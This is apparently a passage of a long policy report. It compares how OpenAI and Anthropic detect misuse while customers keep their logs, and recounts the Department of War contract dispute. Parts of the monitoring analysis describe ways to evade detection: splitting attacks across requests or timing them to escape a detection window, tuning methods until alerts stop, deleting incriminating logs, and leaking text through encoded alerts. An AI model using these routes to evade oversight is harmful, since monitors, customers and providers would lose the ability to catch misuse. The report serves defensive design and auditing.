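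The bank can look up the thief's requests in its own records and cancel the stolen key. If OpenAI has already suspended the account, the bank can appeal and decide which text, if any, to send as evidence.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) mentions a second option, in which OpenAI stores the text and the customer controls the encryption keys. OpenAI was still developing this option in August, but its existing service for customer-managed keys shows how this usually works. OpenAI encrypts the text with one key, then encrypts that key with another that never leaves the customer's key service. To read the text, OpenAI's software must send a request to the customer's key service to unlock the first key. The customer gives OpenAI standing permission to make these requests.

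If Private Safety Processing uses keys in the same way, OpenAI's employees never hold the customer's key, but OpenAI's programs can use it whenever they need to. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says that both companies' software has to decrypt text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. The customer's privacy then depends on which programs can use the key and what they do with the text.

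The consultancy Convective says in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* that the rollout began on 22 September. OpenAI now lists the system in its API documentation.

### Private Retention and Safety Retention

If OpenAI withdraws a customer's exemption for a particular model, it can impose either Safety Retention or Private Retention, the milder alternative with encrypted logs.

| | ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Private Retention | Safety Retention |
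|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | OpenAI |
| Who at OpenAI may read it | Nobody | Nobody, unless the law requires it | Reviewers, if a classifier flags it |
| Stated ground for imposing it | None; the customer opts in | None beyond OpenAI's general right | Reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity" |

Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", is easier to impose because OpenAI doesn't need to suspect anyone of wrongdoing. OpenAI could use it for a customer that can't or won't set up its own storage. Hospitals that have signed OpenAI's health privacy addendum may still process patient records under Private Retention.

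Private Retention may not store every request. For two of the main text services, OpenAI describes the retained material as flagged content and "a sample of requests". Sampling would make the analysis much weaker. OpenAI's data documentation gives no sampling rate, but if OpenAI kept one unflagged request in ten, and an attacker split a break-in into twelve requests that each looked harmless, it would keep about one of the twelve on average.

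Safety Retention lets OpenAI follow up on its own alerts, but only for requests made after it starts. If the bank's account triggered five severe alerts before then, OpenAI can't read the requests behind them unless the bank hands them over.

### A request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

If the bank used Claude Fable with EFS, the request would take a similar route. Anthropic's real-time classifiers would check it first. The prompt and response would then go to the bank's own cloud account as what Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls "Sealed Safety Data". *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The bank would encrypt the logs with its own keys and decide which of its employees may open them.

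Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a key. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted in September that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the window's length. If the window were seven days, an attacker who knew this could send one part of a job every eight days, so that no two parts appeared in the same window.

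When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which Pogorelec says contains neither prompts nor responses. The bank's security team can collect it from the bank's storage or through an API, and feed it into the software that gathers the bank's other security alerts. The team has to open the logs itself to find out what happened.

On Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays within its environment. Customers there should check what is currently available. Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the platforms that offer EFS, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the use of customers' own keys and storage as planned. AWS gives eligible customers ZDR until 31 December 2026, after which it will keep their traffic for up to 30 days.

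Customers can also choose separately whether to use their own storage, manage their own keys and exclude Anthropic's human reviewers. For example, a company could manage its own keys and still let Anthropic's staff review flagged conversations. The comparison below assumes that the customer has chosen all three options.

| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
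| Where the text is | Storage the customer controls | The customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer |
| Whose software reads it | OpenAI's | Anthropic's or the cloud company's |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case |
| What the provider receives | Category and severity | Nothing that Anthropic has announced |
| Who can suspend access | OpenAI, which may act on the signal | Anthropic, under its general terms |
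| How to appeal | The customer may share text as evidence | No special procedure in the announcement |

### What Anthropic finds out

In its September announcement, Anthropic wrote that flags "go directly to the customer and their people take it from there". It did not mention receiving a copy itself. Several things suggest that it learns something anyway, but none is conclusive.

Anthropic still checks each request as it arrives. Under ordinary ZDR agreements, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. If it does the same under EFS, it will know when an account repeatedly triggers a classifier. But these results would be least useful against the attacks that EFS is meant to catch, which are split into harmless-looking requests.

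Anthropic also runs the cross-request search on its own platform. Wells Fargo's security chief said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection". Because it runs the search, Anthropic could easily count how many Safety Cases each customer receives. It may well do so, but it hasn't announced this. Anthropic probably learns least about customers on Bedrock, where Amazon runs the search.

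Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR. If that right also applied to EFS, Anthropic would learn far more, but it would hold the suspicious conversations that customers most want their own staff to review. That would be hard to reconcile with the promise that neither Anthropic nor its partners keep copies, so Anthropic probably wrote the rule with older arrangements in mind. A bank's lawyers should still ask for the contract to state clearly whether the rule applies to EFS.

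As far as public evidence shows, Anthropic has promised its customers alerts about patterns across requests but has not said that it receives any itself.

### Which offenders the alerts expose

The companies that helped Anthropic design EFS wanted protection against cyberattacks, and they already watched for rogue employees. Alerting only the customer makes sense for both purposes. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its key, and it can identify the employee behind a session much faster than Anthropic could. But other offenders have more control over what happens to the alert.

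| Who is misusing the model | Alert to the customer only | Category and severity to the provider as well |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen key | Good, since the customer wants him out | Good, and the provider may see the same pattern at other customers |
| An employee acting alone | Good, if someone investigates | Good |
| A manager who oversees the security team | Poor, since he may bury the alert | Fair, since the provider can ask why the alerts continue |
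| The company itself | None | Fair as a warning, poor as proof |

A company that sells break-ins would receive a Safety Case about its own break-ins. These cases might even help the company avoid detection, because it could see which of its methods the software had detected and change one thing at a time until the cases stopped. OpenAI's customers receive full alerts and could learn from them in the same way, but OpenAI would also see the earlier alerts.

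OpenAI's safety signal is much weaker evidence than the text, since an authorised test might produce the same category and severity as a crime. But it would at least give OpenAI a reason to ask for the authorisation letter. Before Anthropic announced EFS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert, while Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate the case itself (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Under EFS, Anthropic seems to have left both the case and the alert with the customer.

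Anthropic chooses which customers get EFS. Completing the application form in its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* doesn't guarantee access, so a new company with no public record may not be accepted. This helps keep out front companies, but it does little to stop a well-known organisation that misuses the model as a matter of policy.

Anthropic could narrow the gap without reading any prompts by requiring customers to close each severe Safety Case within, say, 14 days and to choose an outcome from a short list, with options such as "stolen key, now cancelled" or "authorised test". It would then see which customers left cases open and which ones closed 50 as authorised tests. A dishonest customer could choose the wrong outcome, but each time it would be making a false statement that Anthropic could use against it in a later dispute.

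Neither system is designed to detect violations of most of the acceptable use terms. Anthropic names misuse involving computer attacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, and OpenAI's spokespeople have talked mainly about cyberattacks. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted in early September that neither company had disclosed the criteria its software applied. A city government that uses a model to track protesters might never trigger an alert, although the evidence would be in its logs. An insurer whose staff approve refusals without reading them almost certainly wouldn't trigger one.

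### Suspensions and appeals

A suspension based on category and severity alone would be hard for OpenAI to check. Only the customer can read the conversation and see that a supposed attack was a training exercise, so the customer has to notice the mistake, find the relevant requests and persuade OpenAI to look at them.

Under its ordinary process, Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts in April 2026. The company complained that it got no explanation and could appeal only through an online form. According to Tom's Hardware, the company got its access back, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive from an automated system. Anthropic made this mistake even though it could have read the company's conversations. A provider that can't read a customer's conversations should ask the customer before cutting off access, unless it has to stop an attack in progress.

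Suppose the bank appeals an alert by sending OpenAI ten harmless conversations and saying that these caused it. OpenAI can't tell whether they are the right conversations, or whether someone has edited them, unless the alert identifies the requests behind it and includes a way to check that their text is unchanged. The provider needs the same kind of check to find out whether the logs are complete.

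As Anthropic describes EFS, a Safety Case doesn't by itself lead to a suspension, so honest customers have less to fear from a false alarm. Anthropic can still suspend a customer under its general terms, but it would need grounds from another source, such as its real-time classifiers, billing records or a tip.

### Proving which program read the logs

Customers have to trust both companies' claims that only automated systems read the text. Confidential computing and remote attestation could replace some of this trust with evidence. Neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentioned either technique, but OpenAI seems interested in them. Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds privacy infrastructure, argues in the talk description *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these techniques can give stronger and more easily audited guarantees than policy alone.

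Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so that even the people who operate the machine can't look inside. Remote attestation lets a customer somewhere else check which program is running there. In the bank's case it could work like this:

1. As the scanning program loads, the processor calculates a fingerprint of its code, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
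2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The bank's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of programs that the bank has approved.
4. If they match, the key service releases the key that unlocks the logs, and only the protected program can use it.

If an employee of the provider ran a different program that copied prompts into a file, the fingerprint wouldn't match and the bank's key service wouldn't release the key. The bank would no longer have to trust the provider about which program was reading its logs.

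But a fingerprint identifies a program and doesn't show what the program does. Someone has to read the source code, confirm that it sends out nothing except alerts, and check that it produces the same fingerprint. If every customer could read the code, a dishonest one could learn how to avoid detection. An independent auditor could read it instead and publish the fingerprints of the versions it had approved.

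The auditor would also have to check how much information the alerts could carry, because a dishonest program could use them to leak text. For example, it could let each combination of category and severity stand for part of a letter. With 16 categories and 4 levels of severity, there are 64 combinations, so each alert could carry 6 bits. A page of 2,000 characters takes about 16,000 bits without compression, so the program would need roughly 2,700 alerts to leak it, which the bank would surely notice. A short alert with a fixed format therefore protects the customer fairly well even against bad code, whereas an alert with a free-text summary could leak the whole page at once.

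Attestation of the scanning program also proves nothing about the servers that ran the model, which had to process the same text before it reached the bank's storage. The bank would have to trust that those servers kept no copy, unless the provider also ran the model under confidential computing.

Tetali lists updates among the system's challenges, along with appeals, incidents and whom each part of the system has to trust. Every update changes the program's fingerprint. If the bank takes three weeks to approve each update, an outdated program searches its logs in the meantime, but if it approves updates automatically, the fingerprint check loses much of its value. The hardware isn't perfect either, since researchers have extracted secrets from several generations of such processors.

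Attestation mainly protects the customer from the provider. It lets the customer confirm that the approved program read the logs, but the provider still can't tell whether the customer supplied all of them.

### Deleted and incomplete logs

A customer that controls its own storage can usually delete the logs in it. The Stack reported in September that customers would store the logs under their own retention policies. *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) reported in November that customers must keep prompts and responses for 30 days. Both reports could be true if customers set their own retention period, with a minimum of 30 days.

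Even a few missing records could ruin the analysis. In the earlier example, twelve suspicious requests raised the chance that an account belonged to an attacker to 84 per cent. If the customer deletes six of them, the remaining six raise it to only about 0.7 per cent. Wiping the logs would look suspicious, but an offender only has to delete the few incriminating records.

A thief with a stolen API key usually couldn't do this, because the key gives access to the model but not to the bank's cloud storage. A rogue administrator might be able to, and the bank itself certainly could. Missing logs are therefore mostly a problem when the offender is an administrator or the bank, and an alert sent only to the customer also fails to expose these offenders.

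The provider could detect deletions without keeping the text. Each time the model answered a request, the provider could calculate a fingerprint of the prompt and response, keep the fingerprint and send the text to the customer. The scanning program would then recalculate the fingerprints from the stored logs and report any that were missing or different. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints for ten million requests would take up only 320 megabytes. Someone who held only the fingerprints couldn't reconstruct the text, but could test guesses about very short prompts unless the provider mixed in a random number and stored it with the log. The fingerprints would also let OpenAI check that a customer hadn't edited the conversations it sent with an appeal.

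Anthropic's term "Sealed Safety Data" suggests some protection against tampering. Even a perfect seal only shows that nobody has altered a record, so the provider also needs a separate count or list to check that no records are missing.

The provider then has to decide what caused the gap. The bank might have deleted the records to hide something, or an employee might have set the storage to erase files after 7 days instead of 30. A fault at the cloud company could also have stopped the transfer. During such a fault, the provider must either hold the text until the storage works again, which arguably breaks its promise to keep nothing, or stop answering requests.

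Neither company's announcement explains what happens when logs are missing, but Anthropic does reject requests from organisations that haven't configured data retention as Fable 5 requires. Following IBM's approach to missing reports, Anthropic could give the customer a few days to explain or repair a gap, then withdraw its strongest models until the logs were complete. A mistaken penalty would then do less harm than suspending the whole account.

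### Features outside the protection

Both systems leave out consumer accounts and some business features. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that data settings stay the same for OpenAI's consumer plans, which never had ZDR. OpenAI also excludes developer services for file storage, batch jobs and fine-tuning from ZDR, because they need to keep the customer's data to work. Private Retention and Safety Retention cover even fewer services, essentially the main ones for generating text, and exclude speech, image generation and live voice conversations.

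EFS works on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft's version should follow soon. With EFS switched on, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs, which companies use for large amounts of work that isn't urgent, and it won't run agents on its own servers. Customers that use their own encryption key also lose a feature that makes Fable answer in a fixed format. A company that has built its claims system around that format would have to rewrite the system or give up control of the key.

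Other features still work but fall outside the protection. If an employee uploads a customer list through Anthropic's file service, Anthropic keeps the list until somebody deletes it or it expires, regardless of what the company has arranged for its prompts. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features. A bank would have to switch them off in its own software and check that they stayed off.

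### Who pays for the checking

EFS customers pay nothing extra to Anthropic, but they pay their cloud company for storing, writing, reading and transferring the data.

These charges should be small. A bank that sends ten million requests a month, averaging 20 kilobytes of text each, would produce 200 gigabytes of logs. At 2 cents per gigabyte, storing a month of logs would cost $4. At 9 cents per gigabyte, transferring each record to the scanning program once would cost $18. If the program fetched the whole month of logs every day, the transfers would cost $540 a month. Agents that read large files would produce far more text, but storage would still cost very little compared with using the model.

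Labour probably costs more. As Help Net Security puts it, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". At the error rates in the earlier example, which assumed a second automated check, a bank with ten million harmless sessions a month would get about 100 false alerts. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. Without the second check, the bank would get 10,000 false alerts, which would take nearly 1,700 hours to review. The reviewers also need clearance to read whatever the conversations contain.

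Gogia said of OpenAI's system that ZDR moves the work of investigating to the customer. A large bank already has a team that responds to security alerts around the clock, but a hospital group with two security employees may not read a Safety Case until Monday. Some of the break-ins in Anthropic's September threat report took only two or three hours, so it may be better for a smaller company to let the provider review the alerts.

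### What a test would have to measure

Gogia thinks OpenAI's design is entirely feasible, since security teams have long worked with signals derived from data they don't keep. He considers verification the hard part. In early September, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* found that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since referred customers to a technical white paper, but a company's description of its own system can't replace an outside test.

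The companies' announcements also contain no detection rates. Anthropic published endorsements from several customers with its announcement, and most praise the control they gain over their data. None of these customers could yet judge how well the finished system catches attackers, because it wasn't available until November.

A customer could measure how often the system misses attacks by hiring testers to stage some in its own traffic. The testers would split each attack across sessions, accounts and days, and mix it with ordinary work. The provider would have to agree beforehand, or it might suspend the customer for the test, but the team that runs the software shouldn't know the dates. If the system caught all of 20 staged attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Bringing that figure below 5 per cent would take about 60 attacks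 without a miss. The testers could also delete some of the logs after an attack to see whether anyone noticed.

Such a test would measure how well the system protects a cooperative customer from thieves and rogue employees. To learn whether the system could expose a dishonest customer, the testers would have to take the role of the customer, with control of the storage and the keys, and count how many of their attacks the provider detected.

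## A customer whose use is secret: the US Department of War

A customer that runs a classified network controls the storage and the keys, and also decides who may enter the building, who may read the prompts and what they may say about them afterwards. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025. In early 2026, the department wanted to use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI accepted, and said its design would let it verify three limits on that use. Anthropic insisted on two limits that it had no way to check, and the department cut it off.

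### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its contract on 27 February and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by "social credit" systems.

The contract itself is looser, permitting use "for all lawful purposes" and tying the limits to existing rules. The published text forbids the model to "independently direct" autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It forbids the model to take over other high-stakes decisions only where the same rules require a human's approval.

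The surveillance limit at first barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced additional wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Axios reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on this wording but had not signed it. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The limit on intelligence agencies is probably the easiest for OpenAI to check, because it concerns who holds the accounts.

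A critic told Fortune (2026) that nothing in the published text would stop the department from changing the policies that the contract cites. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The published extract only weakly supports this reply. It cites one department directive by date, the January 2023 version of the rules on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date.

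The department can revise that directive itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it must then notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days. OpenAI might therefore hear about a change, but it could still have to argue about which version its contract meant.

### What a classifier or an engineer could see

OpenAI runs the model only in the cloud, with safeguards it controls, classifiers it can update, and security-cleared engineers and safety researchers. It says this design "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", so it is promising to confirm that the department complies, as well as to detect violations.

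The design does give OpenAI more than a signature on a contract. If requests pass through its safeguards, a classifier can score each one. But OpenAI hasn't published who receives the scores, whether anyone may take the text off the classified network, or how many of its staff may read it. Even with full access to the text, OpenAI would lack some of the facts it needs:

| Limit | What the text might show | What OpenAI would also need to know |
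|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | A search through bulk location records | Whether the people are Americans, and whether the analyst meant to track them |
| Directing autonomous weapons | A ranked list of targets | Whether an officer approved each target before the weapon fired |
| High-stakes automated decisions | A score or recommendation about a person | Whether someone with authority reviewed it |

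Suppose an analyst pastes in 5,000 phone locations and asks which phones were at the same two addresses on the same nights. This may be ordinary intelligence work if the addresses are in a foreign port, but it may be forbidden surveillance if they are in Chicago. A classifier could tell the difference from street names or coordinates, but not if the analyst had replaced the addresses with codes. An analyst who was tracking a foreign suspect in Chicago could also say that the Americans appeared in the results by accident.

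OpenAI argues that its model can't power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a copy of the model on board. This is persuasive for a drone that has lost contact with its base, but a drone with a working data link could receive instructions from a model in a data centre. The model could also rank 200 targets for another program to pass on to the drones. OpenAI might see the ranking, but it wouldn't see whether an officer studied the targets or approved all 200 with one click.

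When misuse is rare, most classifier alerts are false, and a military network would produce even more false alerts because much of the permitted work would look suspicious. OpenAI could probably catch a crude breach, such as a request to compile files on named American protesters, but it could not verify compliance because it could not rule out other breaches.

Engineers might notice misuse that classifiers don't detect. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that OpenAI's contract allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the military's combatant commands. An engineer working near the planners could notice if nobody was reading the target lists. When Microsoft reviewed the Israeli ministry, it had no comparable witness who was free to tell headquarters.

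OpenAI's engineers may not be free to do so either. A clearance normally gives access only to what a person needs for the job, and an engineer couldn't describe a classified operation to a manager who lacks the right clearance. The engineers' job is also to help the military use the system, so those who ask too many questions about what it is used for may be left out of later meetings.

All four companies' agreements also allow the department to brief the companies on its missions and the problems it wants AI to solve. These briefings could provide evidence of the department's purpose that the prompts lack, but the department chooses what to include.

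### What the contract documents show

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain what the company can check, but the government blacked out the entire section. The documents about Google and xAI contain no such section. However, The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI won better terms.

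A second report, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), describes a clause about national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the department proposed this in a draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. The department also denies that any active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

The documents don't settle the matter. None of them is marked as a draft, and on 6 February both sides signed a paper indicating that OpenAI accepted a contract version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that the document wasn't final. The lawyer promised the correct version but gave no date. The 27 February contract keeps the heading above the disputed clause, but the text beneath it is blacked out.

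Refusals are useful on a classified network because they work even if nobody outside can read the prompts. But they also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. So a military customer would have reason to ask for fewer refusals even if it intended to obey every limit.

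Contract databases can show outsiders which parts of the military buy from a company, though not always easily. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found a $3.5 million deal with the military's cyberwarfare command that was visible only to people logged in to the federal procurement site. The deal was active when OpenAI made its 2 March statement about intelligence agencies. It doesn't contradict that statement, because Cyber Command is separate from the NSA. But the same officer has led both, so someone who knew only the statement might have thought OpenAI was further from the NSA's work than it was.

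### What Anthropic could see

The best public description of what a supplier can see of a classified system comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

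These two limits were "purely contractual". Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the department or one of its main contractors, it couldn't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a new version, which the department and the cloud companies would test before use.

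Much of this account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Anthropic had a strong motive to stress how little it controlled, because the government had accused it of being able to sabotage military systems. But the government offered no evidence against his account. If his account is right, Anthropic could not have used its own systems to detect a breach of either limit.

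Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has more or less confirmed this. When Bloomberg asked him whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

A supplier has to ask how its product is used when the customer keeps that use secret. In Anthropic's only known attempt, an executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working.

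Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. The California judge found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. When Google suspects abuse, it normally questions the customer. The department instead used Anthropic's question as evidence that the company was dangerous, which gives other suppliers good reason not to ask.

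### The argument about a veto

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its contractors or any federal agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

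Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The government has a serious argument that elected leaders should control military operations because they, unlike a company, answer for how the country fights. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold or change critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm.

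It is less clear how far Anthropic was asking for such a power. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, its leaders wanted the department to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company's permission, so the objection is sound for those two uses. But Anthropic asked for no say in any other operation, and the judge found no evidence that it wanted any restriction beyond the usage policy. A limit that both sides accept in advance is a term of sale, and the department was free to move to another supplier, which Amodei offered to help it do.

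Anthropic's veto would also have depended on the department's honesty. Anthropic could not see prompts, so it would not have known that an officer wanted an exception unless the officer called.

### Two designations and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, and under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged its exclusion under the first law in California and under the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

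The government changed its account of the danger during the California case. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The judge noted that Michael had written the department's risk assessment while negotiating the contract. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

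On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that open insistence on contract terms was not the kind of covert attack that section 3252 covers. The department could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on the 2018 law, by two votes to one. The majority read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as finding that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised. Anthropic's lack of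 a remote switch didn't help its case, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department will need new versions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law required deliberate subversion and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Her argument is more persuasive than the majority's, at least about this case. All AI developers shape their models through training, so under the majority's reading the department could probably find the same risk in any supplier that refused one of its terms.

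On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Unless it does, the exclusion under the 2018 law stays in force despite Anthropic's victory in California.

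The majority's reasoning could also be used against OpenAI, which has more control over a running system than Anthropic had because it can update its classifiers while the department is using the model. If OpenAI blocked a request that it considered illegal surveillance but the department considered lawful, it would be denying the department the use of the product, and the department could cite the September ruling. Accepting the "all lawful purposes" term makes OpenAI's position safer than Anthropic's only as long as OpenAI doesn't enforce its own reading of "lawful".

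### Enforcing terms against the department

OpenAI says that if the department broke the contract, "we could terminate it". Anthropic's experience suggests that doing so could be expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its agreement with the department.

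Most of that loss would come from other customers. Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and more than 100 enterprise customers told the company they were worried about the designation. The government later conceded that no law allowed such a broad ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. By then, at least one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to another company's model for its work with a federal agency.

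The courts may not act quickly enough to prevent such losses. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war.

The department would lose much less if one supplier left. It has classified-network agreements with Google and xAI as well as OpenAI, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. But replacing a model takes time. Just after calling Anthropic a security risk, the government wanted six more months of service from it, and The Intercept cites a report that the military used Claude to identify targets in Iran after the ban. Officials also kept talking to Anthropic about using Mythos. A supplier with an unmatched model has some leverage, at least until a rival catches up.

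A supplier would also struggle to prove a breach. The prompts, the target lists and the officers' approvals would be classified, and the department decides who may see them. OpenAI could end the contract on suspicion but might be unable to tell its shareholders or the public why.

Someone inside the government is better placed to check. Claude Gov's monitor already recorded risk scores but could not interrupt an operation, so it gave Anthropic no veto. The department could send such scores to an inspector with a security clearance who sits outside the chain of command. The inspector could read the flagged prompts, question the officers and tell the supplier only whether the department had kept to the limits. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that companies shouldn't be making decisions about warfare that are a state's responsibility, and such an inspector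 would largely meet her objection. Until 2029, Congress requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It could ask for a similar report on surveillance, though the supplier would still have to trust the government to check itself.

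## An audit clause for an AI contract, worked through

The Department of War could stop a supplier from checking almost anything. A commercial bank has less power over its suppliers and might accept an inspection if the contract specified what the inspectors could see, which few AI contracts do today.

### What current contracts allow

Anthropic requires its commercial customers to "cooperate with reasonable requests for information" about compliance with its usage policy, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Its terms set no deadline for an answer and do not let Anthropic inspect a customer's systems or send an auditor. A customer could describe its review process in a one-page letter, and Anthropic would have no agreed way to check whether the description was accurate.

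The duty still gives Anthropic some leverage. It is in the same section as the duty to follow the usage policy, and Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is violating that section. A customer that refuses to answer might therefore lose access even if Anthropic can't show any misuse. But the request has to be reasonable, and the vagueness that helped defeat 118's application in the English High Court could also defeat a demand for 3,000 loan files.

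Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service have the same duty. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes an August 2025 version of Anthropic's terms that repeats the sentence word for word. Anthropic is the seller there, so it has the right to ask questions even when Amazon holds the prompts.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement doesn't require customers to answer such questions or allow inspections. OpenAI can suspend a customer or ask a court to stop the abuse, but it has to rely on evidence it already has. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, the current version dates from January 2026, so customers should check the newer text. OpenAI's November 2026 service terms also make customers responsible for supervising AI agents and reviewing what they do, but don't require customers to show that they did so.

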